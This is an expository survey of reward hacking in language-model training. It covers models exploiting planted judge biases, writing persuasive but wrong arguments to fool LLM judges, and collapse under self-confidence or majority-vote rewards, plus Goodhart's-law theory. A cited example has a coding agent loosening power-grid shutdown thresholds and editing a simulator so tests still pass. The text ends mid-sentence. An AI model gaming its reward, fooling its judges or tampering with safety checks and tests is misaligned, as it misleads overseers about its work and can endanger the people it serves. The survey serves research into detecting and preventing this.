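An ordinary judge uses a rubric to give each answer a clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a certain feature and to 0 otherwise. The total score is the clean score plus αb, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. If the feature is self-praise, a boastful answer with a clean score of 0.4 gets a total of 0.9, which is higher than the 0.8 for a modest answer with a clean score of 0.8.

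Eight runs covered four features (certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise) and two sets of questions, one about following instructions and one about health. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bias toward the feature in six of the runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to come across it in time.

The model began to exploit blessings in health answers at about step 68, but did not exploit self-praise until step 460. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each feature appeared in good answers early on. Blessings were about equally common in good and poor answers, but self-praise was more common in poor ones, so training discouraged it at first. This pattern held fairly well across the six runs, though six is a small number.

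The damage could be large. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

An AI agent that saw only the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores estimated when the exploitation began. Its estimates were never more than six steps outside the range the researchers had calculated with full information. But each run had one large, artificial bias, whereas real judges have many small ones. The "clean" judge was also a language model, with unknown biases of its own.

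### A judge that answers one question

Judges can also score an answer without a rubric by answering a general question about it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes a method that uses a judge's response to "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "yes". In a test on school mathematics problems, where the results could be checked, a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained on the true answers.

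With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write things like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer's order came to $15 and the minimum for free delivery was $18, so the customer had to order $3 more. The model gave 12 as the answer at the start, added up the order as $18, and then wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12".

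### Why more judges help so little

A model can learn to fool several judges at once, though this might be harder than fooling one. When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the model itself and three other models, accuracy collapsed in the same way. The model had found bad arguments that most of the judges accepted.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

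n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, used 21 combinations of model and instructions as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so they were worth only 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) ≈ 2.6 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two, and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) ten judges were worth about 3.5.

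Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Mixing families also reduces the effect of any judge's preference for its own output. But with a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most 1 / 0.34 ≈ 2.9 independent ones. A panel such as Mahmoud and colleagues' is more useful for checking a model than for training it, because a model that never trains on the panel's scores can't learn the panel's weaknesses.

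### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the true answer to a small share of the problems before asking whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training when the judge saw the answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly but didn't collapse when it saw only 1%.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. This is plausible, since the same model was both answering and judging, but they didn't test it. Another possible explanation is that the reward is logarithmic, so a trick can gain much less than an obvious error loses. Suppose the judge says "yes" to an honest answer with probability 0.90, and a trick raises this to 0.99. The logarithm rises from −0.105 to −0.010, a gain of about 0.095. If the judge can see that the answer is wrong, it might give "yes" a probability of only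 0.0001. The logarithm then falls to −9.21, a loss of about 9.1.

The model can't distinguish the problems with known answers, so it can't limit the trick to the others. If 10% of the problems have known answers, the trick gains an average of 0.9 × 0.095 ≈ 0.09 and loses 0.1 × 9.1 ≈ 0.91. With 1%, the gain and loss are both about 0.09, so the trick roughly breaks even. I chose these probabilities for illustration, but they fit the results.

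A judge that gave ordinary scores between 0 and 1 would offer less protection. The trick would gain 0.09 on most problems and lose at most 0.9 on those with known answers, so if 1% of problems had known answers, it would gain about ten times as much as it lost. A company that uses rubric scores would probably need a larger share of known answers.

### Goals without known answers

Training a model on questions with known answers helps keep it accurate on other questions only if it can't tell the two kinds apart. A maths problem with a known answer looks like any other. But if a company knew the right answers only to questions about drug doses, its AI adviser could learn to be accurate about doses and still flatter people about their quarrels.

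The company would also need trusted labels for some of the quarrels. It could follow up with a sample of users, but whether a man makes peace with his brother may not show whether the advice he got was good or bad. The logarithm that makes a few correct labels so effective would also make a few wrong ones harmful, because the model would receive a large penalty for giving good advice.

The judge can also work out its own answer before grading. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this cut the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method works when the judge can solve the problem. If the judge were grading advice about a quarrel, it would show only whether the adviser agreed with the judge.

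Human critiques could substitute for known answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a limited number of them to train a model that predicts whether a judge's reasons match those a person would give. Judges trained with this model did about as well as judges trained with human critiques of every case. Such training might teach a judge to recognize when a cheerful message would hurt a friend who has lost his job, but the judge would still be learning from the critics' opinions rather than the friend's feelings.

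Companies can still base part of the reward on the parts of a goal that they can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which training on a mixture of checkable problems and open-ended questions scored by rubric worked better than training on either alone. For reading comprehension, Rentschler and Roberts combined two rewards, one for matching the known answer and one based on a judge's opinion of whether the passage supported the model's answer. On a separate test of whether models stick to a passage that contradicts common knowledge, the combination scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for known answers alone, but it lowered average accuracy on the original kinds of questions from 62.1% to 57.0%. Every training question had a known answer, so the experiment doesn't show how few known answers would be enough for an open-ended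 goal.

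## A model's own confidence or agreement as its reward

A company can also do without a judge and reward a model for being sure of its answers, or for giving the same answer each time. This costs little, because the reward comes from answers that the model writes during training anyway. It also needs nobody who can grade the answers, which matters for problems that are too hard for people. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested the idea on mathematics problems. They kept the right answers out of the training but used them to see how the model was doing. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and an LLM is a large language model.)

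### Confidence and agreement

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. One measure of its confidence in an answer is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens it chose:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>…y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, |y| is the answer's length in tokens and π is the policy. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a reward of −0.34. If all three had a probability of 0.9, the reward would rise to −0.11. A variant called self-certainty rewards the model when its probabilities for all the possible next tokens are far from equal.

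To reward agreement, the training program has the model answer the same question N times and takes a vote:

r(x, y) = 1 if y gives the most common of the N final answers, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets 12 four times, 15 three times and 20 once. Each of the four answers of 12 receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, even if the right answer is 15.

Both methods assume that a model is more confident, or more consistent, when it is right, but nothing in the reward tests this. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a reward based purely on confidence is not tied to a known answer, a real outcome or a human rater's judgment.

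### How the majority answer takes over

As in training on human ratings, a penalty of strength β often discourages the model from leaving its starting policy, so that chasing the reward doesn't ruin its other abilities. If π<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π<sub>0</sub>(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the model makes some answers much more likely than they were.

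At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't increase the total. This is true only if r(y) − β log(π(y) / π<sub>0</sub>(y)) is the same for every answer. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 must therefore have a log ratio that is higher by 1/β. Under majority voting, the most common answer has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, so the update multiplies its odds by e<sup>1/β</sup>. If its share of the model's answers was p, the new share is

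p e<sup>1/β</sup> / (p e<sup>1/β</sup> + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds by about 2.72. An answer with a 40% share has odds of 0.67, which rise to 1.81, a share of 64%. Two more updates take it to 83% and then 93%. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the 40% answer is wrong and the right one started at 30%, the right one falls to 18%, 8% and then 3%.

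The odds compound because He and colleagues measure the penalty for each update from the policy that the previous update produced. If the penalty were always measured from the original policy, the share would reach 64% and stay there. But a fixed reference keeps the model close to the original policy only if β is large enough. At β = 0.005, a value they tried, the formula lets the odds grow by a factor of e<sup>200</sup>, and in practice the penalty delayed the model's decline by only about 40 training steps. Their default runs had no penalty.

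He and colleagues prove that the share of the majority answer approaches 100% if the most common answer stays the same throughout training and every update makes real progress. The proof uses a stricter version of the second assumption, in which each update must cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy. With full updates, the gap to 100% eventually shrinks by a factor of e<sup>1/β</sup> per update. Real updates are only partial, so the gap shrinks more slowly.

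The assumption of a stable majority is safest when the vote is large. With only eight answers per vote, an answer the model gives 40% of the time will sometimes lose to one it gives 35% of the time. When He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 answers per vote, the majority answer never changed. Its share started between 7% and 15% and reached at least 98.5% on all four problems within 50 steps.

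The theorem covers only majority voting, but most confidence rewards have a similar effect because they give the highest reward to answers the model was already likely to produce. He et al. call this *sharpening*.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues used majority voting to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. At first, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems matched or exceeded that of the same model trained on the right answers. With more training, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, which researchers call *model collapse*.

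Changing the settings mostly changed when the model collapsed. Even with the most stable combination they found, it collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems. Taking more answers per vote made the collapse come sooner, even though it should make the vote more reliable. With 32 answers per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted a full pass.

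Confidence rewards also caused failures. One such reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favors short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, but a hundred give less than 0.00003, so the model learned to be too brief. Rewards that average over the tokens don't have this bias, but the model padded its answers with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

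To test whether training was correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using the average log probability as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

### Why more problems can make it worse

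He et al. trained the model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. It was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, although more training data is usually safer. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few dozen problems through small local changes, whereas hundreds of problems force a change in its general behaviour.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact explanation. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers and a parameter of its own. There is also one shared parameter that moves all the answers the same way, such as a general liking for one number. If z<sub>i</sub> is the model's leaning on problem i, it changes at the rate

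(η/N) F(z<sub>i</sub>) + ηλ² F̄

where η is the learning rate, N is the number of problems and F is the pull of the majority vote. F̄ is the average pull over all the problems, and λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each of them. The problem's own parameter gets only a 1/N share of the training, but the shared one learns from every problem.

As long as different problems favor different answers, their effects cancel and F̄ stays close to zero. A chance lean towards one answer upsets this balance and reinforces itself while the model is still undecided about most problems. Having more problems slows the model's progress on each one, which gives the lean more time to grow. In one set of simulations, with more than about 536 problems, the model gave the same answer to everything and its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than guessing. Doubling λ would cut this threshold to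 about a fifth of its value.

Ding then trained a small neural network to say which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version in which no parameter could push all the answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared push, the collapse returned. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks, but Ding hasn't tested it on pretrained language models. Measurements taken before training also underestimated how often the networks would collapse.

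A language model can fail in the way Ding describes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model trained by majority vote on science problems. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in water, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. All its attempts at each problem ended in 0, so they all got full reward.

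### Learning from wrong answers

Training a model on its own majority vote can make it more accurate than that vote originally was, so the training does more than make the model surer of its existing answers. On 30 competition problems, the most common of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After He and colleagues trained the model on the same problems by majority vote, without the right answers, its single attempts were right 68.1% of the time on average.

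Even training on problems that the model gets wrong can help. He and colleagues picked six problems where the answer with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained on each one separately. The model became surer of its mistakes, but it also began to correctly answer two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong also improved its results on competition problems.

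The theorem can't explain this because it treats each problem in isolation, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, show that at practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. The other problems in the batch determine whether the model gets better or worse at it.

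Suppose each of 100 problems pushes the model one unit in a shared, useful direction and three units in an unrelated direction of its own. The useful pushes add up to 100 units. The unrelated pushes mostly cancel because they point in different directions, leaving about 3 × √100 = 30 units. With 10,000 problems, the totals would be 10,000 and 300. Wrong votes do little harm if each is wrong in a different way, but the effect of a mistake shared by many problems grows as fast as the useful part.

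Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the update from each set of rewards with the update from the right answers. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, corrected for sampling noise, so that 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. For majority voting it was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models tested. They then marked some of one model's answers wrongly on purpose:

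| Wrong marks | Given at random | Given by a rule favoring short answers |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values slightly above 1 come from the noise correction.) Random mistakes did not change the direction of learning, but the same number of mistakes that followed a shared rule eventually turned the model away from the right answers.

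The benefit also appeared on problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its most common answer was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain. On a set of 500 test problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

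This explanation doesn't cover the model trained on one wrong problem at a time, because nothing else in the batch could cancel the mistake. He and colleagues suggest that such training makes the model more decisive in general, which helps where its most confident answers tend to be right. Its most confident answers did tend to be right on the two problems that improved. Some of the gains may have little to do with voting, since Qwen models are known to improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

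Collapse can still occur even when errors cancel. Wilson and colleagues studied only the first 20 steps, when most mistakes were still specific to one problem. Even over nine steps, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. A habit such as answering 0 to everything is an error shared across problems, so averaging over more problems can't remove it.

### Which models benefit

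Rahman and colleagues compared models from two families, Qwen and Llama, on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. Majority voting worked only for Qwen models with extra training in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Models rewarded for self-certainty collapsed in every setting. This seems to conflict with the slow decline that He and colleagues found, but they used a different model and made only one pass through the data.

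The models that collapsed had often reached high rewards faster than the successful ones. Rahman and colleagues looked at models trained on a few problems with known answers and found that the Llama model often gave right answers that its reasoning didn't support, which suggests it was memorising them. Another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the answers, and the researchers checked a small number of its verdicts by hand. The Llama model also gave more varied answers than the Qwen models, so a lack of variety wasn't the problem.

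They then tried to repair a Llama model by training it on 43,500 maths problems before reinforcement learning. The model benefited from majority voting when this training included full written reasoning, but not when it included only the final solutions. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained beforehand on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Majority voting seems to work best when the model has already learned to reason well by some other means.

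### Goals with no answer to check

Advice about a quarrel has no final answer that a program can count. A company could still take a vote by reducing each piece of advice to a verdict, such as whether to apologise, or by grouping answers with similar meanings. But if the model tells a man in 60% of its answers that he did nothing wrong, three full updates with β = 1 would raise this to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The increase would be the same whether or not he was in the right.

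Errors in advice are also less likely to cancel out than slips in arithmetic. A sycophantic model, like those Cheng and colleagues tested, tends to take the user's side in quarrel after quarrel, so its errors tend to lean the same way. For the same reason, Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail in subjects where misconceptions are widespread. Adding more quarrels to the training set wouldn't help if the model took the user's side in most of them.

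The company might not notice. In the mathematics experiments, researchers could see accuracy falling because they had the right answers. Without those answers, they would have seen a reward climbing steadily towards its maximum. Some failures are obvious to anyone who reads the output, such as endless repetition or the answer 0 to every question, but others are harder to spot. When Ding added a bonus for using both possible answers equally often, the small network stayed confident and gave a balanced mix of answers, but its accuracy still fell to chance.

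These studies rely on known answers in ways that are easy to overlook. He et al. propose choosing which model to train by how many steps it can be trained for before collapsing. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, and they measure accuracy by comparing the rewards with the right answers, even though they say the method requires none. Using this method for advice would first require another way to tell when the model had collapsed.

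The more reliable remedies add a check beyond the model's own confidence or agreement. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the model's votes to pick a candidate answer to a maths problem and a proof checker to decide whether to reward it. He et al. also had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, where testing a solution is much easier than finding one. This worked much better than rewarding confidence, and accuracy kept improving. But checking whether advice was good is hardly easier than giving it.

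*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) takes the reward from a model in a different family when nobody can check the answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), using other models' votes as the reward raised a small model's maths score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points using its own votes and 5.5 using correct answers. Rewards from other models help only with mistakes that those models don't share.

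Rewarding agreement could still be useful for a model that usually gives good advice but sometimes lapses, since training would make it give good advice more consistently. To find out whether its model is like this, a company would need trusted labels for at least some of the advice.

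## Why optimising a proxy separates it from the goal

Ratings, rubric scores and majority votes are very different signals, but learners have kept raising all of them after the target stopped improving. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after a remark that Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in the 1970s. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (The word "target" here means whatever people aim at, which is the proxy.)

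The law doesn't specify when an agent loses by aiming at a proxy, or how much. The loss depends on the kind of errors the proxy has, and is sometimes very small.

### Picking the highest score

Write the proxy score M as the target value G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Suppose that target values and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers that score 4 then have an average target value of 2. A score that high usually requires both a high target value and a large positive error, and because the two vary equally, each contributes half on average. If the errors had three times the variance of the target values, answers that score 4 would have an average target value of only 1.

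An agent that picks the highest of many estimates should therefore expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. For example, if a man ranks 100 jobs by estimates like these and picks the best, its estimated value will average about 3.5 and its true value about 1.8. He still does much better than if he picked at random, which would get him a job worth 0 on average. If he could see the true values, he would pick a job worth about 2.5.

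Halving every estimate would prevent the disappointment, but he would still pick the same job. The correction changes his choice only if some estimates are more reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 corrects to 3 / 1.25 = 2.4, whereas a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 corrects to 4 / 4 = 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the target. If the target has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then for a high threshold m

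E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the target varies more than the error, this is always positive, so answers keep improving as scores rise. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the target still improves among the top answers, even though its correlation with the score fades. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all answers but about 0.27 among those that score above 4. A company that checked only its highest-scoring answers might think its judge was nearly useless, even though the judge had picked out some of the best.

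When all the variables are normally distributed, the average target value changes linearly with the proxy score. If raising the score improves the target at first, it therefore continues to do so. This relationship can't explain progress that later reverses, as it did for the medical model trained on rubrics.

### Rare, large errors

Suppose a judge scores advice perfectly, except that it adds 10 points to any answer containing a certain phrase. The phrase appears in one answer in a thousand and is equally likely in good and bad answers. The judge would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. The table shows what happens when an agent keeps only answers above a minimum score.

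| Minimum score | Answers with the phrase | Average target value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.88 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

Raising the minimum from 1 to 2 improves the advice. When the minimum is 4, almost every answer that meets it does so because of the phrase, and the advice is barely better than average.

In this example all the errors are the same size, so a minimum well above 10 would start to select for quality again. A *heavy-tailed* error distribution has no largest error, and the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential, such as e<sup>−t</sup>. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average target value approaches what it was without selection as the minimum rises.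 If the errors instead have a light enough tail and the target has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

The usual penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the starting policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, so they score above 1,000 once in a billion tries. A new policy that did so once in a thousand tries would raise the average score by at least about 1, with a divergence of 0.013. Scoring above a million once in a million tries would raise the average by as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003. If the starting policy's probability were e<sup>−t</sup> instead, the divergence would be close to 1 in both cases.

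When the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high average score while behaving almost exactly as before. If the target is light-tailed, its average value also hardly changes, so almost all of the extra score is error.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two small open reward models have heavy tails. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from a language model looked roughly normally distributed. The other model's scores for random text also looked light-tailed. They then searched for text that would get an extreme score. The best text they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging, but a stronger search might find a worse case, and a light tail in the scores is only indirect evidence of a light tail in the errors.

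### Errors that depend on the target

If a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, optimising the proxy hard should keep helping. Researchers have repeatedly seen it do harm, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the target.

In one of their examples, a judge is exact about very good and very bad answers but unsure about middling ones, with target values between −1 and 1. Its errors on those have a standard deviation of 2 and average out to zero. An answer that scores 10 is almost certainly a middling one with a lucky error, because a true 10 is far rarer. However high the agent sets its minimum score, the average target value levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but better answers still have an advantage among the middling ones.)

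Optimisation can also do harm when the proxy's error depends on the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which the target averages 1 and the largest errors tend to occur on the worst answers. In one version, answers that score above 100 have an average target value of about 0.01. In another, large errors are rarer, but the average for those answers is even lower, at about 0.0001, because an answer has to be worse to get a large error. This could happen with advice if the most flattering answers were also the most harmful.

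*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so its errors have many ways to grow. Because the true goal can't be written down, nobody can measure the tail of the error distribution or say in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early.

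Their uncertainty about the tail is justified, but it doesn't show that the strong form is likely. The theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails. The uncertainty also makes it hard to set a limit, because a developer who can't locate the breaking point doesn't know how early to stop.

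### Four types of failure

So far the agent has only chosen among existing options. It can also change the world to raise its score, and other people can respond to what it measures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types of failure:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | A woman expects the warmest guest at a party to become her best friend, but he was just in an unusually good mood |
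| Extremal | A link that holds in the usual range breaks at the extremes | Close friends phone more often than acquaintances, but someone who phones forty times a day isn't closer still |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does nothing for the target | Close friends know each other's birthdays, but memorising a colleague's birthday doesn't make him a close friend |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | A rich man trusts people who praise him, so people who want his money praise him |

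The types need different remedies. Meeting the guest five more times would show whether he is usually so warm, but keeping a more accurate list of birthdays won't turn colleagues into friends. The rich man could stop rewarding praise, but his admirers would look for whatever he rewards instead.

### Which proxies an agent can hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy so that performance on the true reward is poor. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

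This is a very demanding condition, as a small example shows. Suppose a friend can say nothing, offer comfort or be honest:

| What she does | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Offers comfort | 1 | 2 |
| Is honest | 3 | 3 |

The proxy ranks honesty, comfort and silence correctly. But if she is honest half the time and silent the other half, she averages 1.5 on both the proxy and the target. Switching to constant comfort raises the proxy to 2 and lowers the target to 1, so the proxy is hackable.

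Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the target can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant. A constant proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from. If the agent has only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The friend's proxy would be both useful and unhackable if she had to pick a single action and stick to it.

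Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so the harsher result applies to them. But it shows only that some change would raise the proxy and lower the target, not that training would make that change. For example, a friend who fully optimised the proxy in the table would always be honest, which also scores highest on the target.

### Staying close to a policy that works

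In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The friend's proxy isn't hackable by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition, because the policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the target.

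The definition also suggests how to constrain the agent. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy is then r times the target plus an unrelated remainder of size √(1 − r²). How far a new policy π can raise the remainder depends on its *chi-squared divergence* from the base policy π<sub>0</sub>:

χ² = Σ π<sub>0</sub>(y) (π(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y) − 1)²

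The remainder can add at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy, so

gain in target ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1. If χ² is 1, the target must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the target might have fallen. Penalising chi-squared divergence therefore gives some protection against this. In a task with many steps, the penalty has to cover which situations the agent ends up in as well as which actions it takes.

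Chi-squared divergence is also far more sensitive than Kullback–Leibler divergence to the trick of making a very rare answer much more likely. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.013, but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000. A simpler safeguard, which *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* discusses, is to cap how much more likely any action can become. With a cap of ten times, the one-in-a-billion answer could occur at most about once in 100 million tries.

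A company still needs trusted labels to estimate r. And beating the base policy means little if the base policy already flatters its users.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising a proxy separates it from the goal. They used a fixed reward model, which they called the gold model, to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised against the proxies. One method was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

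Best-of-n moves the policy by a divergence of K = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √K, the gold score followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 when n was about 150. It would fall to 0.75 at about 22,000 answers and to zero at about 24 million. The curve for reinforcement learning has a similar shape, with ln d replacing the d inside the brackets.

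The "true" reward in this work came from a larger model, so the curves show a small model's scores diverging from the larger model's. They can't reveal errors that both models share. If both overrate confident advice, for instance, the "true" reward will keep rising as the advice becomes more confident.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues report that methods which learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise, sometimes before completing one pass through the data. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before. Judges that reason before they score do better on validation tests, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a model trains against them.

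Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for the best number of answers to sample in best-of-n. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a gold model, then tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. In others, optimising the proxy lowered the gold score from the start, so it was best not to optimise at all. Their method can find the best n, but it needs a sample of true scores.

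They also state a theorem that the true reward can change direction at most once as n grows, which is too strong. With the phrase that adds 10 points, best-of-n gives an average target value of about 2.3 for 100 answers, 0.9 for 3,000 and 2.5 for 100,000. The value recovers because about a hundred of the 100,000 answers contain the phrase, and the agent can pick the best of them. A developer therefore can't be sure that a rise or fall in quality will continue as n grows.

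The newest measurements concern how much preference data a proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that after M comparisons between answers, an agent's gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Once pM is large, squaring it raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula also suggests keeping the divergence K near ln(pM), since a much smaller K wastes some of the data and a much larger one risks optimising for errors.

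To test this, they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and ln M alone explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two. The square root fit better for the larger proxies. The shape stayed much the same when noise changed a third of the labels.

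Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the law with human preferences, and their theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others. If the law holds for advice, a company that has already collected many ratings will gain little from collecting more of the same kind.

### Capable agents with fixed objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. The agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy for the designer's preferences over outcomes. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. It could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then change the simulator so the tests still pass.

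The paper compares an agent that knows nothing with a capable agent that has an irrelevant objective. The first, like a robot with random settings, falls over and does little harm. The second may rearrange the world to suit its objective, which is much worse. The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold between these two levels.

Their first theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if the agent is to reach the threshold:

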